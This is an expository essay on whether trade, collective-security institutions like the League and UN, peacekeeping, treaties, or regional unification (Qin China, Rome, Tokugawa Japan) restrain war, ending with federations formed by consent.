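Neither kind of trade does much to stop states from arming. Trade increases the economic losses from war, but a state can usually build missiles without losing trading partners. In the arms game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, each state would still arm unless its partners stopped trading with it for doing so, and they seldom do. Britain and Germany were major trading partners throughout their naval race.

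### When a state expects to lose its trade

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that expected trade matters more than present trade. In his account, a state that depends on foreign goods and expects to keep getting them has good reason to stay at peace. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker. This is a commitment problem, because a supplier cannot bind itself to keep selling.

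Japan is Copeland's most striking case. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut it off in the summer of 1941 in response to Japanese expansion. Japan's leaders knew that their stocks would run down within a couple of years. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. According to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine about American foreign policy, Copeland argues that Japan had tried hard to make peace until the embargo.

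Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991, and judged that economic dependence played a moderate to strong part in 30. He also counted his own theory as supported in 86.7% of cases, presumably meaning 26 of those 30, since no whole number out of 40 gives that percentage.

The reviews collected by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, praise the scale of Copeland's work, but Benjamin Fordham doubted the way Copeland counted cases. Copeland chose only periods that ended in a crisis or war, which left out countries such as Britain and the United States after 1896. These had little military conflict, perhaps because they had so much trade to lose. Copeland also counted China as a great power in the Opium War but not in the Korean War. Fordham thought that Copeland had neglected politics inside Japan, where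 assassinations had helped to put uncompromising men in charge. Other leaders might have backed down when faced with the same embargo.

Fordham did not dispute the central idea. He pointed out that the trade a country loses through war is future trade, so Copeland had improved the older liberal theory more than he had refuted it.

### Dependence as a weapon

A state can also cut off trade to get its way, and some states are much better placed to do so than others. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, attribute this to hubs, the points through which a large share of a network's connections pass. Networks of money, information and goods tend to develop them. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, which they call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

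Banks, for example, send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. The United States and its European allies together could make SWIFT hand over data and disconnect a country's banks, as it did to Iran's in 2012. Washington can also oblige the large American internet companies to provide information, but it lacks the domestic legal means to make them cut off another state.

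Liberal theorists had expected dependence to run both ways. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the main developers of the theory of interdependence, thought that networks would have several hubs and that inequalities between them would shrink over time. In *Foreign Affairs*, Edward Fishman offers a test for when they have not shrunk. He says a chokepoint requires a near monopoly. The dollar is used in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, the American firm Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets.

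The United States and China have both used these positions since the chip controls of 2022. In December 2024, after Washington widened those controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. In April 2025 it placed export controls on seven rare earths, and in October it announced a much broader set. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, China suspended the October rules and the minerals ban, and the United States agreed to delay a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's controls had helped make Washington back down.

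The truce has been renewed only for short periods. In November 2026 China extended the rare-earth suspension to 10 January 2027 and the minerals suspension to 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that China still requires licences for these minerals and forbids their sale for American military use. In the same month the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres and announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

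Mutual dependence restrains both governments for now, since each can seriously harm the other. It also gives both a reason to develop their own mines and chip factories, and as they succeed they will have less trade to lose. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. Trade can therefore postpone a conflict without ending the competition for power, which now includes competition for control of hubs.

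### How collective security is supposed to work

Institutions address the fear of attack more directly. Under collective security, all the members of an organisation promise to act together against any member that attacks another. An ordinary alliance protects its members from outsiders, whereas collective security protects them from each other. The plan has several steps:

1. Every member promises not to attack the others and to help any member that is attacked.
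2. When fighting breaks out, a council decides who the aggressor is.
3. The members stop trading with the aggressor and, if that fails, send troops.
4. Governments see this coming, so those tempted to attack give up the idea.
5. Members then have less to fear and can reduce their own forces.

Collective security resembles the answer that the peaceful tribes might give to Schmookler's ambitious tribe, and it depends on members keeping their word when doing so requires sacrifice. Suppose there are ten states and one attacks another. Stopping the attack would take 16 units of effort, so the eight remaining states would contribute 2 each. Deterring future attacks is worth 3 units to each of them, so each gains by helping. But a state that stays out gets the same deterrence without contributing if the others act. If three stay out, the remaining five must contribute 3.2 each, which is more than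 they gain, and the joint response collapses.

If the victim is remote and the eight states value stopping the attack at only 1 each, nobody helps, even if they share the costs perfectly. If instead the aggressor is so strong that stopping it costs five times as much, each share is 10, and the promise is worthless against the state that everyone most fears.

### Manchuria and Ethiopia

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, was the first attempt to apply collective security worldwide. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises counted as having attacked all the others, which were to cut off trade with it at once. The League's council could only recommend military action. The United States never joined, so the world's largest economy was free to trade with any aggressor.

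In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a piece of their own railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese and began occupying the region. China appealed to the League, and the council sent a commission under the British politician Lord Lytton. By the time its report appeared a year later, Japan had set up a puppet state there. In February 1933 the League's assembly voted 42 to 1, with Japan opposed, to endorse the report and refuse to recognize the new state. Japan then left the League. No member imposed sanctions, since Britain had little wish to fight in East Asia and could not count on American help.

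Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 was a better test of the League because Italy was weaker than Japan and closer to its strongest members. The council named Italy as the aggressor within days. About fifty states stopped buying Italian goods and stopped selling Italy arms, but they left oil off the list of banned exports, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France hoped to keep Mussolini as an ally against Hitler, and their foreign ministers secretly drafted a plan to give him much of Ethiopia. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week.

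The simple account of collective security leaves out the possibility that a state may need the aggressor's help against another state it fears more. Keeping its promise to a distant victim then means giving up that help, which Britain and France were not willing to do for Ethiopia.

### The United Nations and the veto

The founders of the United Nations tried to correct the League's weaknesses in 1945. They gave the Security Council authority to order sanctions and authorise force, and all members promised to carry out its decisions. But the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each received a permanent seat and a veto. The veto prevents the organisation from voting to go to war with a great power, but it also means the council cannot order sanctions or authorise force against any of those five states or anyone they choose to shield. Article 43 of the Charter also required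 members to make troops available to the council, but they have never concluded the agreements needed to do so.

The Security Council could back its first large war only because the Soviet Union was not there to veto it. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the council because Taiwan's government still held China's seat. The council called on members to help South Korea and asked the United States to command their forces. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, although most of the foreign soldiers were American. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the council could do little more.

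For the next four decades the Cold War usually kept the council from acting on matters that divided the two superpowers. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, as the Cold War was ending. In November the council authorised members to use "all necessary means" to remove Iraq. The Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out early in 1991.

In his 1994 afterword, Schmookler thought the rescue of Kuwait from Iraq was about as good a precedent as the world could then hope for. Iraq's army was large enough for its defeat to matter, but Iraq was not so powerful that nobody dared to confront it. He acknowledged that the motives were mixed, repeating a joke that the Americans would have stayed at home if Kuwait had exported broccoli. But he believed that even a rescue undertaken for oil would make it harder to abandon the next victim.

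Bosnia was the next victim. In 1992, Serb forces began besieging its capital and driving non-Serbs from their homes. The council sent aid and peacekeepers and passed resolutions, but it also applied an arms embargo that hurt the poorly armed Bosnian government most. Schmookler wanted outside powers to insist on neutral arbitration and back it with superior force. If they would not risk ground troops, he thought they should at least punish the attackers with air power, which would make other governments more hesitant to commit aggression. He observed that Serb forces became more cooperative whenever NATO seemed ready to act and resumed their attacks when the threat faded.

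Events after he wrote gave him some support. In July 1995 Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which the council had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. The small Dutch peacekeeping unit there did not stop them. NATO began a sustained bombing campaign at the end of August, and the parties signed a peace agreement before the end of the year. Croatian and Bosnian troops were also winning on the ground that summer, so the bombing was not the only cause of the agreement.

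Schmookler proposed a United Nations army of half a million, permanent seats for Germany and Japan, and a rule that at least two permanent members must object to block a resolution. Under that rule, many vetoed resolutions would have passed. They include the February 2022 resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Russia alone vetoed, with eleven members in favour and China abstaining, and several resolutions calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, which the United States alone vetoed. But no vote would have made other states willing to fight a nuclear power.

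### Can institutions help without enforcing anything?

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) made the leading case that international institutions can. He accepted that states are selfish and that nobody can compel them, but argued that they miss many agreements that would benefit all of them, because each is unsure what the others are doing and negotiating from scratch takes time and effort. Institutions set common standards, collect information and bring the same governments together year after year. A government that cheats is therefore more likely to be noticed and has more to lose from a bad reputation. In terms of the repeated game, institutions help create the conditions in which the threat of future retaliation keeps the peace.

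Russett and colleagues write that international institutions can also mediate quarrels and teach governments to see their interests more broadly. In 1967 NATO's secretary-general, Manlio Brosio, helped mediate between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, although the alliance existed to deter the Soviet Union.

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer replied in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95) that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change, so the institutions have little influence of their own. He also objected that Keohane's theory deals with cheating, but states also worry about relative gains. If an agreement brings one state 5 and its rival 10, it may leave the first state in danger even though both are richer. He added that most of the evidence came from trade and other economic matters,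 where a state that is cheated loses money, whereas in military matters it may lose a war before it can respond.

Keohane and Lisa Martin answered in 1995 that worries about relative gains are strongest in special circumstances, for instance when only two states matter and attack is easy, and that even then institutions can help by assuring each side that it is getting a fair share. They also asked why governments would spend so much on institutions that have no effect. Mearsheimer's objection is strongest where survival is at stake and surprise is possible. It is less persuasive for the many disputes between states that could each survive being cheated, which was Jervis's point about the security dilemma.

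Shared membership of international organisations was associated with 23% fewer disputes, but states that get on well also join more organisations together. Russett and colleagues could not fully separate cause from effect. They tried three methods of estimating influence in both directions at once, and the results contradicted each other.

### What peacekeepers achieve

The best evidence of United Nations success comes from peacekeeping. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, which the organisation developed largely in the 1950s as a way to act when the great powers would not fight. The troops normally go in with the consent of the parties. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna compared civil wars that ended with and without peacekeepers, and found that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. The raw figures understate this effect because peacekeepers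 tend to go to the hardest cases.

Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) studied civil wars in Africa and compared months with more and fewer United Nations troops. Their model predicted 106 civilian deaths a month with no troops and fewer than two with 8,000. Unarmed observers did not have the same protective effect. The size of the drop is probably partly due to conditions that also made it easier to deploy troops, but other researchers have repeatedly found effects in the same direction.

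These results concern civil wars. Peacekeepers also need permission to stay, whether from the host state or the UN Security Council. In May 1967 Egypt told the United Nations force on its border with Israel to leave. It left, and the two countries were at war within three weeks. In Rwanda in April 1994, the Security Council cut its mission from about 2,500 troops to 270 after the genocide had begun. Peacekeeping can reassure parties willing to stop fighting, which solves part of the commitment problem, but it cannot hold back a strong state that wants a war.

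### Do treaties work?

Most cooperation between states takes place through treaties, of which there are more than 250,000. A team led by Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier spent ten years collecting studies of the effects of treaties. The team found 224 quantitative evaluations, pooled the estimates from the 82 of higher quality, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

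*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, finds that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended results. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security, including arms control, mostly did not. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make treaties more effective.

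This seems to support Mearsheimer, but only in part. Trade treaties work without a world police force. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that wins a dispute may raise tariffs against the offender, which often pleases the winner's domestic industries. Punishing a government that tortures its own citizens brings no such benefit, so few states do it. Where treaties did have an effect, the team found that it came mainly through persuasion and changing norms, which is closer to Keohane's view. Even trade enforcement depends on powerful members. The United States has blocked appointments to the organization's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

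The studies may understate or overstate a treaty's effect. A treaty can change the behaviour of countries that never signed it, which makes the signatories look no better than the rest. Governments also tend to sign treaties that commit them to what they already intended to do, which makes the treaties look more effective than they are.

### The United Nations in 2026

The United Nations, the organisation that comes closest to representing the whole world, is short of money. In January 2026 its secretary-general, António Guterres, warned member states of "imminent financial collapse". Unpaid dues had reached a record 1.57 billion dollars at the end of 2025, and he expected the cash for the regular budget to run out by July. The organisation's rules also required it to credit members for money it had not spent, including money it had never received. The United States, which is responsible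 for 22% of the regular budget, owed most of the arrears. In February it paid about 160 million dollars towards a debt of more than 4 billion, including peacekeeping.

Peacekeeping suffered first. In October 2025 the United Nations announced that it would withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers from nine missions because it expected to run short of money. The Security Council had already decided, under American and Israeli pressure, to end its mission in southern Lebanon on 31 December 2026.

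Some members are also leaving parts of the system. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and in the same month Trump ordered his government out of 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. Other disputes are about who may join or speak for a country. The United States vetoed full membership for Palestine in April 2024, and the General Assembly responded by voting 143 to 9 to give it additional rights. Taiwan has had no seat since 1971, when the Assembly gave China's place to the government in Beijing.

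Guterres began a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025, the UN's eightieth year, to cut costs, review thousands of old instructions from member states and merge overlapping agencies. The General Assembly cut the regular budget to 3.45 billion dollars for 2026 and approved the loss of thousands of posts. Supporters hope a smaller organisation will work better, but the programme does not change the Security Council's powers.

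The permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council are much harder to change. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats, and African governments want at least two for their continent. Rivals such as Italy and Pakistan oppose new permanent members. The council has grown only once, from 11 members to 15 in 1965. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto. The state that cast it must explain itself or stay silent in public, but the debate does not overturn the veto. An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the council, so any of the five can block an amendment that would abolish its veto.

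## What happened when one power united a whole region by force?

International institutions have never been able to restrain their strongest members. In a few regions, including China, the Mediterranean and Japan, a conqueror avoided this problem by defeating every rival. These histories are only a partial test of what a single order does to the competition for power, because each empire still had outsiders beyond its borders.

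### China after the Warring States

In the third century BCE, at the end of the Warring States period (about 475–221 BCE), seven kingdoms were fighting for control of China. Competition had changed them much as the parable of the tribes predicts. They replaced hereditary nobles with appointed officials, registered households for taxes and conscription, and copied each other's reforms. Qin, the westernmost kingdom, went furthest, and even rewarded its soldiers with rank and land for the enemy heads they brought back. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the other six. The historian Sima Qian, writing more than a century later, reported that Qin had killed about 400,000 prisoners after a battle in 260 BCE. Many modern historians don't believe that number, though they agree that the wars were extremely bloody.

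Unification ended the wars between the kingdoms, and the First Emperor tried to keep them from starting again. He melted down confiscated weapons, demolished walls between the old kingdoms and moved their leading families to his capital. According to Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, Qin abolished feudal titles, sent its own officials to govern each district, and imposed one script, one currency and one set of weights and measures. It also standardized the length of cart axles.

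The Qin dynasty had fallen by 206 BCE, 15 years after it united the country. When the First Emperor died in 210, two of his closest advisers forged an order telling his eldest son to kill himself, and put a weaker son on the throne. A band of conscripts rebelled the next year, and within months nobles were restoring the kingdoms Qin had conquered. Sima Qian wrote that rain had delayed the conscripts and that they faced execution for arriving late, so they had nothing to lose by rebelling. But Qin legal texts found in 1975 set only a fine for labourers who arrived late, and excused delays caused by rain. The next dynasty's historians may therefore have exaggerated Qin's cruelty, although its enormous demands for labour and soldiers are well documented.

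Jia Yi, a statesman of the Han dynasty that followed Qin, thought Qin had kept ruling by the methods it had used to conquer, when holding an empire required different ones. In his view, selection for power had produced a state that was very good at defeating rivals but had little else to offer once they were gone.

### Struggles that moved inside the state

Later dynasties lasted much longer. By one count that Dincecco and Wang cite, a single authority ruled China for more than 1,000 of the years between 1 and 1800. They also compared land conflicts between 1000 and 1799, when Europe had nearly 85 sovereign states on average and China had 1.5. They found 856 conflicts in Europe and 1,468 in China. More than 65% of the Chinese conflicts, or over 950, were rebellions or civil wars, so China had more internal conflicts than Europe had conflicts of all kinds.

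The comparison is rough. The figures come from separate catalogues, and the European list is mostly individual battles and sieges, so it does not show how many wars there were. Almost every war in a united country is internal by definition, as Yuhua Wang points out in Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*. The Scholar's Stage blog post *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?* objects that categories from Western history sometimes fit Chinese history poorly. The economic historian Mark Koyama (2021) reads the record differently in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, reporting that war was more common in Europe but that the most devastating wars before modern times took place in China.

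Unity may make wars rarer and larger because it raises the stakes. Suppose two generals have an even chance of beating each other and each would lose 3 by fighting. A border province worth 4 is not worth a war, because each general can expect to win only 2, but a throne worth 10 is, because each can expect to win 5. The generals could both gain by dividing the empire's offices and revenues peacefully, but the commitment problem arises again inside a single state, because whoever becomes emperor can later arrest the other.

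The Taiping war of 1850–64 was the worst example. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations and believed that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers captured Nanjing in 1853 and ruled much of the lower Yangtze valley for a decade. Most estimates put the deaths at 20 to 30 million, largely from hunger and disease, though some are as low as 10 million or as high as 100 million. Nobody counted the dead, so historians infer the number from population registers that were unreliable even in peacetime. The usual estimate is higher than the 15 to 20 million deaths commonly attributed to the First World War.

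The ruling Qing dynasty had more than 800,000 regular troops on paper, but they could not defeat the rebels. Local landowners raised their own armies, and the largest, from Hunan, had about 130,000 men. Wang argues that the state lost its monopoly on violence to such forces, which eventually overthrew it. The last emperor abdicated in 1912, and within a few years generals were fighting over the country much as the Warring States had done.

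Unity did have some benefits. For more than a century after 1683, most of China's core provinces were at peace, and the population roughly doubled. But peace depended on a strong central government, and a struggle for power resumed whenever the government lost that strength.

### Rome's long peace and its wars for the throne

Rome had to become extremely militarised to unite the Mediterranean. Koyama notes that it was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE. Once it had defeated its main rivals, it needed a much smaller share of its people in the army. The table gives his estimates for Rome and several later states.

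| State | Year | Size of army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | 225 BCE | 160,000 | 5.3% |
| Roman Empire | 100 CE | 360,000 | 0.6% |
| Qing China | 1700 | 800,000 | 0.5% |
| England | 1600 | 18,000 | 0.45% |
| France | 1695 | 400,000 | 2% |
| Prussia | 1750 | 150,000 | 4% |
| Sweden | 1707 | 120,000 | 8.5% |

Large empires could get by with few soldiers for their size, whereas some of Europe's competing states armed almost as heavily as early Rome had. A small state could sometimes avoid arming heavily too, as Elizabethan England did because the sea protected it.

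Augustus defeated his last rival in 31 BCE. For the next 265 years, Romans fought only two long wars over the throne, in 68–69 and 193–197 CE, along with a few brief risings. Most people in the interior never saw an enemy army. Provinces that rebelled fared much worse. The Roman historian Cassius Dio wrote that 580,000 people died in the fighting when Rome crushed a revolt in Judaea in 132–135, though that figure is probably too high.

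In 235 soldiers murdered the emperor Severus Alexander. Over the next fifty years the Senate recognised about 26 emperors, most of whom died violently. For over a decade after 260 the western provinces had their own emperors, and the rulers of Palmyra, a city in Syria, took over much of the east. Aurelian reunited the empire by 274, but his own officers killed him the following year. A lasting recovery began only when Diocletian took power in 284. There is no reliable death toll for the wars of this period, which overlapped with a severe epidemic.

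Rome had no settled rule of succession, so any general with enough troops could make himself emperor, and a popular general was in danger from the reigning emperor even if he did not want the throne. In simulations by Gavrilets and his colleagues, chiefdoms lasted longer when chiefs stayed in power longer, which suggests the same weakness. But outside pressure partly caused the disorder. Persians and Germanic peoples were attacking on several fronts, and the large frontier armies Rome needed to stop them gave more generals the means to seize power.

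Schmookler expected such struggles. He thought governed societies were often still subject to a kind of anarchy, because whoever had won power controlled the law. People who are good at seizing power then shape a society from inside, as conquering tribes do from outside. On this account, unification removes competition between societies but makes competition within the empire more important, and the empire also needs a peaceful way to replace its ruler.

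### How the Tokugawa kept the peace in Japan

Regional lords in Japan fought each other for more than a century before Toyotomi Hideyoshi brought them under one rule by 1590. After his death, Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in battle and in 1603 became shogun, or military ruler. His family governed until 1868. The Tokugawa's last campaign against their original enemies ended in 1615, and after a rebellion in 1637–38 there was no serious civil war until the 1860s. About 14,000 villagers joined that rebellion, according to Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). The rebels and their families numbered an estimated 37,000, and most of them are thought to have died. In 1838 the head of the Dutch trading post at Nagasaki thought that no other country was so peaceful (quoted in The Japan Times, 2014).

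The Tokugawa let their rivals survive, and some 260 lords kept their own lands, taxes and warriors. From 1635, they had to travel regularly to the shogun's capital, Edo (now Tokyo), with a costly retinue, and their wives and heirs lived there as hostages. The system kept the lords short of money for a war, and checkpoints on the roads stopped guns going into the city and hostages coming out. The shogun left the lords a good deal of freedom at home as long as they showed obedience in public and kept disorder out of sight. This single order worked without a monopoly on armed force because no lord could expect to use his forces successfully.

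### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, presented Tokugawa Japan as a hopeful example for disarmament in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Japanese gunsmiths had copied Portuguese matchlocks in the 1540s, and within decades Japan was among the world's leading users of firearms. Perrin argued that after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two hundred years and went back to the sword. According to the Nippon Foundation, one reason he gave was that they wanted to recover a code of ethics that guns had destroyed. Kirkus Reviews, summarising the book, called the return to the sword the only time anyone had successfully turned back the clock. The book appealed to people who hoped the world could give up nuclear weapons in the same way.

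Enomoto reports that Japanese historians reject this account because the archives record many guns. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 and the lord's warriors only 200. Villagers used their guns mostly to hunt and to frighten boar and deer away from crops. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) gives an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation throughout the period.

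Perrin was closer to the truth about production and improvement. In the gunmaking city of Sakai, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year by around 1700, or below 50 by one count. The shogunate controlled the main workshops, and its demand dried up. Japanese gunsmiths had known of the flintlock, a more convenient weapon, since 1643, but it never came into general use.

People also stopped using their guns against each other. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water, and some well-armed villages held back for fear of it. Lords and protesting villagers seem to have had an unwritten agreement not to shoot at each other. Enomoto thinks demand for weapons fell partly because villagers could now rely on their domains for protection. This is roughly what Jervis's account of the security dilemma predicts,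 so a common authority may be able to end the use of a weapon long before it can collect every example. The lesson may not apply to nuclear weapons, because even a few hidden ones could destroy cities.

### What Perry's ships exposed

In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo with four warships and a letter from President Fillmore asking Japan to open its ports. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, the ships' cannons shocked the Japanese and left the shogun with no choice but to receive him. Perry returned the next year with a larger force. Japan's leaders knew what had happened to China when it resisted Britain, and they signed a series of unequal treaties with Western powers. Macmillan's *American Intrusion and the Meiji Restoration* recounts how this humiliation further weakened support for the shogunate, and how young samurai from southern Japan took control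 of the government in 1868 after a brief civil war. The war probably killed about 10,000 people, a tiny fraction of the Taiping war's toll.

Japan fits Schmookler's point that a region that has solved the problem of power among its own people remains open to attack from outside. Ignorance was not the main cause of its vulnerability. In *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, Henry Smith counts as a myth the story that Japan was isolated until Perry opened it, and Japan traded with the Dutch and Chinese throughout the period. By 1842 a Japanese scholar, Sakuma Shōzan, had warned that Edo's coastal defences were poor.

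Japan was slow to rearm largely because of the way it had kept the peace. The shogunate was short of money, and a lord who could fight off the Americans could also fight the shogun. The shogunate eventually had to let the domains arm themselves, and two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led its overthrow. The new government copied Western industry and armies, and within thirty years it had taken Taiwan from China. Pressure from outside had drawn Japan back into the competition for power.

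### Does a united region stagnate?

Many scholars think that unity has drawbacks even when it brings peace. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), argues that the best thing the Roman Empire did for the modern world was to disappear and never return. It had ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20%. In China, by contrast, new empires kept replacing old ones. Scheidel considers Europe's lasting division the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution.

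Division could encourage growth in several ways. Dincecco and Wang model a ruler who needs taxes to pay for a war. He can take the money from rich subjects if they have nowhere to go, but if they can easily move to a neighbouring state, he has to offer them something to stay, such as seats in a parliament. Unorthodox thinkers could also escape persecution by crossing a border. And no single ruler could end a promising venture everywhere. Ming China sent huge fleets as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century, then stopped when opinion at court changed, whereas Columbus found a backer in Spain after Portugal turned him down.

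Peter Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, connects the thesis to selection between polities. Rulers, nobles and commoners would each rather not make sacrifices for the others, but polities where these groups fail to cooperate lose to rivals where they do. In Poland-Lithuania they could no longer cooperate, and its neighbours divided up the country in the eighteenth century. Turchin also cites evidence from China, where gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when the country was divided and hardly at all when it was united.

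The evidence that political division helps societies advance is mixed. Western Europe remained behind the most advanced parts of Asia for centuries after Rome fell, so the benefits of division were slow to appear. Southern India and Southeast Asia also lacked large, recurring empires, and neither had an industrial revolution. Outside threats do not always lead to lasting reform either. Facing formidable northern neighbours, the Song emperor Shenzong began to strengthen China's army and tax system in 1069. Powerful officials, many with family interests in a single locality, had the reforms abolished by 1085, and the dynasty lost the north in 1127.

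Other explanations for Europe's growth include coal, trade, the resources of the Americas and a culture that valued experiment. Scheidel replies that all the leading explanations depended on Europe's division. That reply makes his thesis hard to disprove, because evidence for any rival theory can also be taken to support his. Koyama finds the emphasis on division fairly persuasive but says nobody can yet measure how much division mattered. Turchin wants explicit mathematical models before he will trust claims about what would have happened if a second Rome had arisen.

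Europe's division also did great harm. The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) killed perhaps 5 to 8 million people, and European states took their rivalries to other continents, where they conquered and enslaved people. Koyama describes the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that Europe benefited from having both many governments and a single community of scholars who read each other's work. It seems possible to have such variety without rival armies. Firms, universities and the fifty states compete within the United States, which has been one of the most inventive countries in the world, and western Europe's economy grew faster in the peaceful decades after 1945 than it ever had when its states were armed rivals. In Tokugawa Japan, too, the population probably almost doubled in the first century or so of peace, and trade and literacy spread while guns changed little. Unity seems to have slowed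 military progress more reliably than progress in general.

### Hanson on errors that nobody corrects

The economist Robin Hanson worries more about mistakes than about slow growth. In essays such as *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that cultures, like species, stay healthy only while there are many of them and bad ones die out or lose ground. Firms often develop harmful habits, but other firms replace those that do. A few centuries ago the world had many small peasant cultures, which famine, disease and war tested severely. Today there are far fewer cultures, they change quickly, and wealth and peace let them survive bad choices, so harmful customs can build up. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. Most people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population.

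He thinks a world government would make this worse because it could impose one mistake on everybody. Suppose a society has a 10% chance of making a ruinous error in each generation. A single world society would have about a 12% chance of surviving twenty generations. With ten societies whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 73%. The calculation leaves out the risk that the societies destroy each other, and a nuclear war could ruin all ten at once.

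Hanson and Schmookler agree that competition selects between societies, but disagree about whether to welcome it. Schmookler thought this selection was indifferent to human welfare because it favours whatever wins. Slavery and conscription may have survived it well. A society can also correct its mistakes without collapsing if its members can criticise them or see a neighbour doing better. This reply to Hanson works only where criticism is allowed and neighbours differ, so his argument is a strong reason for any single order to protect variety. By his own account, cultures are already drifting without a world government, so keeping the world divided into states would not be enough to prevent the drift.

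### What changes when there is no outside

A global order would face no outside power that could threaten it as Perry's fleet threatened Japan in 1853. It would also have no frontier to defend, so it would have fewer generals commanding large armies. Such generals were the main danger to Roman emperors in the third century.

A world order might, however, lack the outside threat that helped hold empires together. Turchin notes that all but one of China's unifications began in the north or northwest, near the steppe and its mounted nomads. He thinks that farming societies had to unite on a larger scale to resist them. Koyama likewise reports a model in which a strong threat from one direction produces a single empire, whereas weaker threats from several directions produce many states. If fear of outsiders was the main reason people accepted a distant emperor, a world order would have to give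 them another reason to accept its rule. Tokugawa Japan is the best evidence that this is possible. It held together for two centuries with little danger from abroad, although its people already shared a language and a long history.

Bostrom warned that a singleton, or single global order, could also remove the outside examples and refuges that helped people in failing empires. Japan recovered quickly after 1853 because it could copy foreign factories, schools and navies. Refugees from the Taiping war could reach British-ruled Hong Kong.

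All three empires arose from conquest, and states that unite by consent may not have the same trouble with defeated nobles and ambitious generals. There are too few cases to estimate how often a united world would break down into civil war. Such a war might do far more damage than past ones, since a modern claimant to power could have nuclear weapons.

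## When have independent states united by consent, and why has the world not done so?

Conquest united China, Rome and Tokugawa Japan, and defeated lords or ambitious generals later threatened the peace in all three. A few groups of independent states have instead merged by agreement, including thirteen American states in the 1780s and the Swiss cantons in 1848, after a short war. Political scientists who compare such cases mostly explain them by fear of an enemy. If they are right, the whole world is less likely to unite this way, because it has no outside enemy.

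### Bargains struck under threat

The best-known explanation of why states unite by consent comes from the American political scientist William Riker, who described federation as a bargain between two groups of politicians in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964). One group wants to bring more territory under a single government but is unable or unwilling to conquer it. The other gives up some independence because it fears an outside power or wants a share of what a larger state could win. According to adambrown.info's *Riker federalism in handbook of political science*, he later widened the condition to "a significant external or internal threat or a significant opportunity for aggression".

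A condition this broad is hard to refute, because almost every state has some enemy. Riker named Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah as the threat behind Nigeria's federation of 1954, although Ghana was still a British colony then.

Fear alone also does not explain why states would merge when they could form an alliance. Chad Rector's *Federations*, reviewed by Fenna (2012), starts from this puzzle, since states can usually get security from alliances and wealth from customs unions while keeping their independence. Rector argues that some states come to depend on a partner. A state that has built its railways and industries around a neighbour's market is vulnerable to that neighbour, so it may insist on a federation, which the neighbour can't easily leave.

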